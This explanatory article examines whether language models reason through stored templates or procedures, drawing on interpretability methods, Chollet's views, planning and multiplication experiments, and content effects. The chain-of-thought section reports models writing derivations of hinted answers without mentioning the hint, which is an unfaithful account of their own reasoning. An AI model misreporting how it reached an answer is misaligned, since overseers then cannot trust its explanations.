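# Whether language models can store and apply reasoning as higher-order patterns

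## What it would mean to store reasoning as a pattern

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The training task is not defined in terms of logic, yet models trained this way solve problems that seem to need several inferences in sequence, and the strongest do so at a high level. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem, in one attempt in May 2026. Researchers on both sides of the argument about AI reasoning accept results like this one, but they disagree about what the network has stored that makes them possible. It could be a huge stock of answers, solution outlines with blanks to fill in, or operations that work on material that was not in the training data.

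### How a transformer produces text

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, is four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A vector in a large model can have tens of thousands of entries. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

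Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, always from earlier to later. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each computes something and adds it on. After $L$ layers the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum,

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right),$$

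where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but a layer can leave a result in it for any later layer to pick up, and the result stays until some layer removes it. So an intermediate conclusion could sit in the stream, do its work, and never show up in the output.

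Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. What a head adds at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W x_j,$$

where the numbers $A_{ij}$ fix how much position $i$ draws on each earlier position $j$, and the matrix $W$ picks out what to carry over. These are separate matters, and the separation is important for the whole subject, because it lets a head fetch whatever occupies a certain role without regard to what it is. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in very small models, the induction head. If a rare name appears in a text with some word after it, and the name turns up again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and copies the word that followed. This works for pairings that never occurred in training. It also takes at least two attention layers, one to tag each token with its predecessor and another to do the matching, so even this tiny rule needs two steps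 in sequence.

After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token. This whole run is called a forward pass. To get the next token, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the stack again. The weights (all the numbers in those matrices) are fixed after training, so each pass uses only the weights and the text so far.

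A model can therefore get the facts it uses in an answer from its weights or from the prompt. It learned during training that Austin is the capital of Texas, and that fact is stored in its weights. If Anna is taller than Ben in a made-up puzzle, the model can get that fact only from the prompt.

### An answer, a template and a procedure

Take that puzzle in full. Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carla; who is tallest?

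A network could have stored an association between this wording and "Anna", which is a regularity over particular words. Or it could have stored a template that works for any three names: if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, the answer is X. The template is a higher-order pattern, meaning a regularity over relations and roles. A procedure is also a higher-order pattern, but it can be applied to its own results, so the same step works for three people or thirty. For example, the network could start with any name, find a statement that someone is taller than that person, move to the taller person, and repeat until no statement puts anyone higher. That person comes first in the order. The network could then remove them and start again to find the second, continuing until nobody is left.

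| What the network has stored | New names | More people than in training | Skills learned apart, needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | fails | fails | fails |
| Three-person template | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Procedure | succeeds | succeeds, if there is room for the steps | succeeds, if the parts can pass results to each other |

For the last column, suppose a network has learned to order people by height and, in separate examples, by age. The question "Who is the oldest person taller than Ben?" combines the two orderings.

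However, a network could pass these tests by using shortcuts. The tallest person is the only one never named on the shorter side of a statement, so a network could find that name without linking the statements. A better question uses five people in a row and compares the second with the fourth, since each of those two appears once on each side. If the statements always run from tallest to shortest, a network can also answer correctly by picking whichever name comes first. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning inside language models, describes arithmetic models that did well on a fixed layout but whose performance collapsed when the premises were shuffled. Puzzle length matters too, because a network with a separate template for each length up to ten can't be told apart from one with a general procedure until both are tested on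 length eleven.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the new-names test a mathematical form. Write $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's probabilities for the next token after the text $x$, and let $t$ be a change that preserves the logic. The model is approximately invariant under such changes if

$$d\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. (For a change of names, the experimenter has to translate the names back before comparing.) A second condition asks that the model give a valid conclusion a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Perfect logic would have $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero.

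Højer doubts that language models store reasoning as a pattern. He argues that training rewards likely text and does nothing to enforce either condition. He also argues that a language model is a fixed mapping from a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and that its apparent reasoning is a set of statistical regularities in that mapping. He seems right about training, but being a fixed mapping does not by itself rule out reasoning. A sorting program that accepts at most a thousand lines does sort, though it is also a fixed mapping from bounded input to output. Whether a model reasons depends on how the mapping works inside, and Højer grants that his two numbers would only measure how stable the mapping is from outside.

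In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on a task close to the height puzzle and examined their internal workings. They trained small two-layer transformers on seven images with a hidden ranking from A to G. The training questions compared only neighbours, such as A with B, while the test questions compared items further apart. In one condition, the ranking stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. In the other, the experimenters drew a new ranking for every example and listed the neighbouring pairs in the prompt.

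When the ranking was in the weights, the network correctly ordered pairs it had never seen, at every distance, and did better the further apart the items were, as people and monkeys do. When the ranking was in the prompt, it handled neighbours well but showed no transitive inference. It beat chance on pairs that included A or G, the ends of the ranking, but an end item is always on the same side of its comparisons, so that takes no inference. Geerts and colleagues found induction heads in the network that located the queried pair in the prompt and copied its label. When they added distant pairs to the training questions, the same kind of network learned to order them from the prompt, so the earlier failure came from the training data rather than the architecture.

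The network with the ranking in its weights seems to give each item a number and compare the numbers, and probably did not learn the rule "A exceeds B, B exceeds C, so A exceeds C". Its internal states arranged the pairs along a line by their distance in the ranking, which fits this simpler method. The method gives transitive answers because the order of numbers is transitive. It is more than a memorised answer, since it gets unseen pairs right, but it contains no chain of steps, and the numbers cover only these seven items. Real networks may not fit any of the three levels exactly.

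The same study tested seven existing language models on prompts about sizes that allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. The models did better when the stated order matched the real one (whale, dolphin, goldfish) than when it did not. They may have done so without inference, because a model that has the size of a whale in its weights can ignore the premises. Telling the models to imagine the items on a number line worked better than telling them to imagine a circle, in every model but the smallest, and the difference was largest when real-world knowledge did not help. Geerts and colleagues did not look inside these larger models, so we don't know whether those models use anything like the small network's line.

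### One pass or many

A failure on thirty people is ambiguous as well. A network might hold the right step and have no room to repeat it.

The reason is the fixed stack of layers. Within one forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A conclusion that forms in layer 80 cannot return to layer 10, even if layer 10 holds the weights for the next step. But if the model writes the conclusion down, such as "Dana is taller than Carla", those words enter at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, and every layer can use them. Combining steps inside the activations, without writing them down, is called latent reasoning, while writing the steps out before the answer is called a chain of thought. Pan and colleagues call these implicit and explicit reasoning. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models trained further to write long chains of thought,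 usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to correct answers.

A model might be able to apply the same stored step two or three times in a single forward pass, and hundreds of times if it writes out each step. Anyone who claims that a model can or cannot reason ought to state whether they tested it with or without written steps.

The steps a model writes are not a reliable record of how it got its answer. Pan and colleagues review experiments in which researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the models often wrote out a derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint. Quanta Magazine describes further experiments. The laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers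 at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In other work, between 30% and 60% of the steps that reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

The dots helped, which suggests that the chain of thought is more than decoration. Each extra token gives the model another run through its layers, and the useful computation may happen there even if the text carries no information. A model may write out correct steps that did not produce its answer, or carry out steps that its garbled text does not show. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed also accept that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings remain trade secrets.

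### Looking inside

If a model's text is not reliable evidence of how it reasons, researchers can instead examine its activations, the vectors inside the network. They mostly use four tools, and what they can prove depends a good deal on the tool.

Probing is the simplest. A researcher runs many puzzles through the model, records the vector $h$ at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a fact from it, for instance whether Ben is taller than Dana:

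$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets $w$ and $b$. If the classifier succeeds on puzzles it has not seen, the information is present in $h$. But the classifier belongs to the researcher. No later layer in the model has to read that information, and a fact that anyone can decode may play no part in the answer. *Interpretability without actionability* is a sobering case. The paper, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), trained probes of this kind at each layer to detect hazards, and reports near-perfect internal representations alongside errors that interpretability methods could not correct. Perhaps the corrections were too crude. Still, a nearly perfect probe was a long way from an explanation of the output.

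The logit lens requires no training. It applies the unembedding step, which normally comes after the last layer, to the vector at an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020 and describes a refinement, the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer and gives better-calibrated readings. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens at layer 20, applied to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens is attractive for studying latent reasoning because an unwritten middle step might show up as a readable word. However, it shares the weakness of probing, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 20, and information the model relies on may never appear among the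 top tokens.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output responds. Activation patching does this in three passes. The first runs a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris". The second runs a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third runs the target prompt again but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the source run. When Lincroft and colleagues did this with the layer-20 vector from "Tower", the model placed the Colosseum in Paris. That vector was therefore enough, in that context, to cause the answer. It is less clear which information in the vector mattered, because the patch carries over everything the model had computed about the Eiffel Tower by that point. A patch that changes nothing may only mean that the information is also stored elsewhere.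 Because a single pair of prompts is weak evidence, researchers test many layers, positions and pairs.

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of the four, since they try to trace the route from prompt to answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from as many as 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often match something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones, discard the weak links and draw the rest as a graph. On a small 18-layer model, the substitute's top prediction matched the original model's for only half of a varied set of prompts. The method makes up the difference on each prompt by adding error terms that nobody can interpret, and even then the substitute may reach the same output by a different mechanism.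 The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they didn't explain why information moved between positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added an account of those patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

A graph is a hypothesis that researchers test by intervening in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one prompt, they swapped features for Texas with features for California, and the capital the model gave changed from Austin to Sacramento. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Researchers from several organisations,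 including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method in work published on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, so the evidence for it no longer comes only from Anthropic.

### Four views

The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known defender of the view that models mostly retrieve solution templates and fill in the slots. He distinguishes applying a known solution pattern from building a new one for an unfamiliar problem. Others reject this distinction because they think reasoning consists of recognising patterns, including patterns over relations, in people as well as machines. A more optimistic camp holds that training on enough of the right data leaves general procedures in the weights, which then work on content that was not in the training data. Still others hold that a model stores many short inferences, each learned locally, and solves long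 problems by chaining them, usually in writing.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions that experiments can address. Do models link facts internally, or do they recall a familiar answer directly? Does training make that linking reusable, so that it works on facts the model has never combined? How many steps fit into one forward pass? Does success extend to problems unlike those in the training data?

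## The view that models retrieve solution templates

François Chollet created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. He set out his account of language models in October 2023, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, and he began with a much older system. In 2013 researchers at Google trained word2vec, a small network that gives every word a vector, and found that they could do arithmetic with meanings:

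$$V(\text{king}) - V(\text{man}) + V(\text{woman}) \approx V(\text{queen}).$$

Although nobody had trained the network to do this, the vector difference between "woman" and "man" works as a small function that turns male nouns into female ones, and another vector turns singulars into plurals.

Chollet claims that a large language model contains millions of functions of this general kind, most of them far more complicated. He calls them vector programs. Each one maps points in the model's vector space to other points in the same space. A prompt both selects a program and supplies its inputs. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" act as a key that selects the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

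This database is continuous, whereas an ordinary one holds separate entries. If the user writes "lyrically rephrase this text" instead, the prompt retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same way. The points in between are also programs, so a user can get more out of the model than training put in, although some of it will be false or meaningless.

Chollet describes a model as a store of vector programs, not sentences. A vector program can work on a poem written after training ended, which makes it a template and a higher-order pattern. He offered this as one of several mental models that might be useful, and he did not locate any vector programs inside a network. The idea therefore has to be judged by its predictions about behaviour, mainly that models will do badly on problems far from their training data.

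### A curve and a program

Chollet describes a trained network as a very large curve whose parameters are the network's weights. Training bends the curve until it passes close to the data. A flexible curve fitted to $y = x^2$ at thousands of points between 0 and 10 will give a good value at 3.7, between fitted points, but the fitting does not control its value at 50. A one-line program that multiplies $x$ by itself is right at both. Chollet calls the curve's success local generalisation, and in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024) he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a curve can generalise only in this way. The *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, calls the trained network a static database and says that people can only retrieve information from such a database.

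Chollet favours program search as an alternative, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the examples. One or two examples can be enough, and the resulting program may work on inputs very different from them. But the search takes a lot of computation. With 150 operations to choose from, there are $150^4$, or about 506 million, chains of only four operations. Chollet wants to combine the two methods by having a neural network suggest which programs to try.

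### Two senses of reasoning

Patel pressed Chollet with a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models already scored about 95%. A class has 30 students, of whom a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 minus 6, 10 and 3, which is 11. Patel thought that solving this took reasoning. Chollet answered that it depends on the definition. A solver may have memorized a template for such problems, put in the new numbers and run it, or it may have no template and build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones. He would call either one reasoning, but he thought that building a program was much harder and that language models could only fill in templates.

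Chollet also illustrates the point with equations. Someone who remembers that $3x + 5 = 2$ gives $x = -1$ has stored an answer. Someone who learned at school that $ax + b = c$ gives $x = (c-b)/a$ has stored a template. Someone who knows only the four arithmetic operations, and works out from them how to undo the addition and then the multiplication, has assembled a program. Chollet regards the template as memorisation at a higher level, so high scores on school mathematics did not impress him.

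One piece of evidence he gave Patel was the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter $n$ places along the alphabet:

$$c = (p + n) \bmod 26,$$

where $p$ and $c$ are the positions of the original and the coded letter, counting from zero. Chollet said that models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, and would fail at nine. A larger $n$ makes the task no harder, so a model with the general algorithm should handle them all. He gave no figures, but it is a well-chosen test. Models see tokens rather than letters, which makes any cipher awkward for them, but that can't explain why nine would be worse than three. Still, a model might have a general method that it carries out unreliably, alongside well-practised routines for the common shifts. Failure at nine would look much the same.

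Chollet put more weight on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles he published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what a small child knows, such as counting and symmetry, and the rule is supposed to be new every time. Language models did very badly on them in 2024. Models fine-tuned on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them, so Chollet concluded that they could both read the grids and represent the solutions. He argued that they lacked a way to find a solution program that nobody had given them.

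His position was much more moderate than the claim that models only memorise. He conceded to Patel that people also retrieve templates much of the time. A child who learns addition memorises a program and reapplies it, and a mathematician working on a proof is guided by the shape of earlier ones. He also granted that language models recombine what they have stored a little, because a network has a fixed number of weights and training pushes it to express each new program through pieces it already has. He placed language models and program search on a single spectrum. Language models have millions of building blocks and recombine them shallowly, while the search systems people had built for ARC have one or two hundred and recombine them deeply.

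### The amendment for models that search

Six months later, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the ARC puzzles. Chollet analysed the result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the benchmark. He still summed up ordinary language models as "memorize, fetch, apply", but said this description no longer fit o3. He wrote that handling a new problem requires reusable functions and a way to recombine them. In his view, language models had always had the functions, and OpenAI's reasoning models had now added the ability to recombine them.

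Chollet suggested, while making clear that he was speculating, that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while another model judges which ones look promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. On this account, the chain of thought is the new program, written in ordinary language. According to the figures ARC Prize published with the analysis, OpenAI ran o3 with 6 samples per puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the more expensive one. The token totals work out at about 56,000 per sample in both cases, so the more expensive setting produced more attempts of the same length. The totals don't show whether anything like a guided search took place within an attempt.

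Chollet saw two differences between o3 and the program search he had been recommending. A computer can run a Python program and check the result, but it can't run a program in English, so another model has to estimate how good the program is, and may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing. Not all models that write chains of thought depend on such data. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without human-written examples of them.

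The o3 result also has a weakness, because OpenAI had trained that version on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. Chollet had told Patel that he wanted to see a model succeed without its developers trying to anticipate the test in its training.

Chollet nevertheless stood by the amendment. Willison, a programmer who collects Chollet's remarks on his weblog, quotes him in January 2025 as saying that a system that passes the original ARC has "non-zero fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, and Chollet added that a pass gives little indication of how much of it a system has. He did not change his view of models that do not search. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that GPT-4.5 was far larger than its predecessors but hardly better at ARC.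 In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation.

More recent models make the amendment look more important. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that turned unfamiliar game worlds into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening in them, which sounds very much like assembling a program.

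Every token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass through fixed weights. Chollet does not say so, but if enough passes in a row can assemble a new program, the weights must hold more than finished templates. They must also hold some information about how to assemble programs, such as which piece to try next and when to go back. A judging model might do part of this work, but its weights are fixed too.

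### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory fed models corrupted reasoning traces, came to a similar view by studying planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns the exact record stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, so the result resembles many things in the training data and may match none of them. He compares testing models to a job interview in which the candidate has to explain why manhole covers are round. The interviewer can't tell whether a good answer comes from reasoning or from having read the question beforehand.

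His group got around this by disguising the question. In Blocks World, an old planning puzzle, the solver must find a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the puzzles. When the group replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. Conventional planning software solves the renamed puzzles without difficulty.

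A model with a proper template ought to pass a test that uses new names, so GPT-4's result on this task suggests that it used something cruder than Chollet's vector programs. The names may have caused some of the failures, because they included words like "attack" and "feast", whose ordinary meanings interfere. Later in 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved about 98% of the plain puzzles and about 53% of the disguised ones. It still depended on familiar wording, though much less than GPT-4 did.

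### What the Markov argument rules out

The argument that a language model is only a fixed mapping, which Højer makes, rests on a piece of probability theory. If a model can take in at most $L$ tokens at a time, then

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = \kappa(x_t \mid x_{t-L}, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

In a Markov process of order $L$, the next symbol depends only on the last $L$ symbols. Its kernel, the function $\kappa$, here stands for the whole language model. Højer adds that a chain of thought merely applies the same $\kappa$ repeatedly.

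The formal claim is correct for a model with a fixed window, and it implies some limits. Text that has left the window cannot affect the output. The model cannot solve problems of every size, because some do not fit in the window. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that never stops must eventually return to a window with the same contents as an earlier one, and it then repeats the same text endlessly.

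The fact that $\kappa$ is a Markov kernel rules out little else, because it leaves open how the network computes $\kappa$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible full windows. No computer could hold a table of that size, so the network has to calculate the probabilities from far fewer weights. It might look up similar cases, fill in a template or run a general algorithm, and $\kappa$ would still be a Markov kernel. Applying the same rule repeatedly is also compatible with following a procedure, because each application works on a window that includes the results of earlier ones.

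Højer acknowledges that discrete Markov models are simple compared with modern language models, and that writing a chain of thought makes a model strictly more expressive. His remaining argument is about the training objective. But some trained networks contain circuits that act on variables, so the objective does not prevent a network from learning logic.

### Multiplication, 2023 and after

The best-known experimental case for template matching is *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They studied tasks that break down into small steps, including long multiplication and logic puzzles, and drew each problem as a computation graph. Each input and intermediate result is a node, and arrows run from each value to the results computed from it. For $6 \times 47$, the graph contains $6 \times 7 = 42$, the written digit 2, the carried 4, $6 \times 4 = 24$, and $24 + 4 = 28$, which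 give 282. The size of the graph measures how much work a problem takes, and researchers can check how often a given part of the graph occurs in training data.

GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers. This drop is too steep to come only from errors made at a constant rate per step. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so if each step had the same chance of going wrong, accuracy should have fallen only to about $0.59^{16/9}$, or 39%.

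Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at new problems of the sizes it had trained on, which included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit products. But on four-digit by three-digit products, it was right only about 2% of the time. Training on written-out steps did not fix its failure on larger problems. Pieces of the computation graph had appeared in training more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the models match pieces of graphs they have seen and combine them, without learning the whole method.

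That was a fair reading of the models of 2023, and it is close to what Chollet would have predicted, but the figures are now out of date. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested newer models on multiplication in September 2024. GPT-4o still struggled beyond four digits by four, but the reasoning model o1 reached nine by nine with decent accuracy. Deng and colleagues had also trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. They first trained it with the steps written out, then gradually removed them. With ordinary training, the same network got no further than four digits by four. So the network was large enough to do the calculation, but ordinary training didn't teach it how. However, GPT-2 Small was tested on numbers of the same length as those it had trained on, so a template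 for nine-digit numbers would have been enough to pass.

### Can interpolation produce a new program?

Chollet argues from architecture that a model is a curve, that curves generalise only near their data, and that models therefore can't solve new kinds of problem. But the nearness that matters is in the model's internal space, where two problems that look nothing alike on the page can be close together if the network represents the roles in them in the same way.

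There is also a simple way to get a new program out of old curves. Suppose a network has learned to approximate two functions from separate examples, with $\hat g$ standing in for $g$ (find the people taller than Ben, say) and $\hat h$ for $h$ (find the oldest person in a group). Let the errors be at most $\epsilon_g$ and $\epsilon_h$. If the output of $\hat g$ falls where $\hat h$ is accurate, then

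$$\left|\hat h(\hat g(x)) - h(g(x))\right| \le \epsilon_h + K\epsilon_g,$$

where $K$ is the most that $h$ can magnify a small change in its input. Both parts only interpolate, but training need never have contained the combination. So interpolation does not exclude new programs. It does make long ones fragile. Within one forward pass the functions have to sit in the right order in the stack, and if $K$ is above 1, the possible error grows with every step. Writing a step down removes the first limit, and it helps with the second because a definite word discards small errors. That fits rather well with Chollet's finding that the breakthrough came from models that write at length.

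He may accept much of this. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might search for programs and combine them, he replied "Possibly. Why not?" and then pointed to the models' failures on ARC. His case against ordinary language models therefore depends much more on how they perform than on what a curve can do in principle.

Patel's main counterexample was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. Later work weakened the example somewhat. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise and found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated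 example sentences. They found no evidence that models made effective use of the grammatical explanations.

Other evidence in 2024 also supported Chollet's view. The best language-model approach to ARC at the time, by Jack Cole, briefly retrained a small model on each test puzzle before answering and reached about 35%. Chollet said such a model would get 1% or 2% without that step. A frozen model given examples in its prompt was a much weaker learner than one whose weights could change.

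Even weak adaptation counts, though. An induction head is a fixed circuit, yet it can copy a pairing that first appeared a few lines earlier in the prompt. Chollet's reply about Gemini is also weaker than his argument requires. A template that can accept a rule and apply it does more than one that only accepts a name or a number. It is closer to an interpreter, like the software that runs Python, which stays the same but can run programs written after it was installed.

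## The view that reasoning is itself pattern recognition

If a stored template can accept a rule and apply it, filling in a template seems to differ little from reasoning. Some researchers think there is no difference between the two.

Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said in the 2024 podcast *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* that most intelligence is pattern matching, and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a lot of it.

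### A hierarchy of associative memories

An associative memory stores pairs, each made of a key and a value. Given a query, it finds the key most like the query and returns the value stored with it, even if the query is noisy. An attention head does something very similar. Its weights are, up to a scaling constant in the exponent,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}},$$

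where $q_i$ is a query that the head computes at position $i$ and $k_j$ is a key that it computes at position $j$. If one key fits far better than the others, its weight is close to 1 and the head returns almost exactly what that position holds. If several keys fit, the head returns a blend.

Bricken described two uses for such a memory. It can repair a damaged pattern, as when someone recognises a face through rain. It can also recall a sequence, such as the alphabet, by using each retrieved letter as the query for the next. Stacking layers creates the hierarchy, because after the first layer each query mixes information from several tokens, and later layers can then match combinations instead of single tokens. Bricken extended the idea to the MLPs, which he treated as a long-term memory filled during training.

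Patel asked whether the series of deductions that takes Sherlock Holmes from a tattoo to a culprit was just higher-level association. Bricken thought it was, and that Holmes would hold many clues in working memory and query them repeatedly, with each partial result shaping the next query.

A memory queried with its own results fits the definition of a procedure, so Bricken credits ordinary language models with much more than Chollet does. But the range of inputs the procedure can handle depends on what the keys match. Someone who has memorised the pairs A–B and B–C has only a list of facts, which doesn't help them recite an invented alphabet. An induction head can continue an invented alphabet that has appeared once in the prompt, because it applies a rule about positions. Both are association in Bricken's sense.

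Bricken also argues from biology. In the 1980s Pentti Kanerva designed an associative memory whose circuit turned out to resemble the core circuit of the cerebellum, and Bricken found in his graduate work that attention closely approximates Kanerva's algorithm. Though striking, the resemblance is weak evidence about what deduction requires, because many animals share the circuit, including fruit flies.

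### Margolis and the chess masters

The idea is older than language models. In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Margolis argued that thinking rests on recognising patterns and that the process is "intrinsically a-logical", meaning that logic does not produce the results, though they may still agree with it. The psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan, who have revived the theory, quote his description of cognition as "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues".

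Margolis called the basic step "jumping", or settling on an interpretation after taking in only some of the cues. He arranged cognition as a ladder, and the psychologist Dominic Massaro, in a review of the book, lists its rungs as simple feedback (a moth steering towards a light), pattern recognition, learning, choice, judgment, reasoning and calculation. On this account, reasoning is judgment plus language, and logic and mathematics belong to the top rung, calculation. Margolis therefore wanted to explain rule-following through pattern recognition, whereas most theorists had tried the reverse.

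Some of the best early evidence that expertise depends on stored patterns came from chess. In experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master had stored many familiar configurations and could take in several pieces as one unit, but had no better memory in general. Strong players also calculate, working through moves and replies. The experiments measured recall, so they don't show how much choosing a good move depends on recognition.

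### Content effects in people and models

If people reason by matching patterns instead of applying rules, the content of a problem should affect their answers even when it is logically irrelevant. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that it does. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but most people don't turn over the 7. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is that beer drinkers must be old enough to drink, though the logic is the same.

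*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on the selection task and two others. Both groups did better with realistic versions of the selection task, and both judged syllogisms partly by whether the conclusion was believable. Massaro had objected to Margolis that the effects in the selection task were small and hard to replicate, but the newer experiments found them again in people.

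Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect more exactly and looked for its cause. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types. Some were valid with a false conclusion: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. Others were invalid with a true one. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on each kind, the content effect is

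$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right],$$

where "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A model that ignores content scores 0, and one that judges only by content scores 1. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, accepted every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. Its content effect was 0.348 when it answered directly and 0.096 when it wrote out its steps. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write long reasoning, the figures were 0.213 and 0.014.

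Researchers computed a validity direction by subtracting the models' average activation before "invalid" answers from the average before "valid" ones. They computed a plausibility direction the same way from judgments of true and false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions from two other yes-or-no tasks were nearly unrelated to the validity direction, so the similarity isn't just a shared representation of "yes". Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid".

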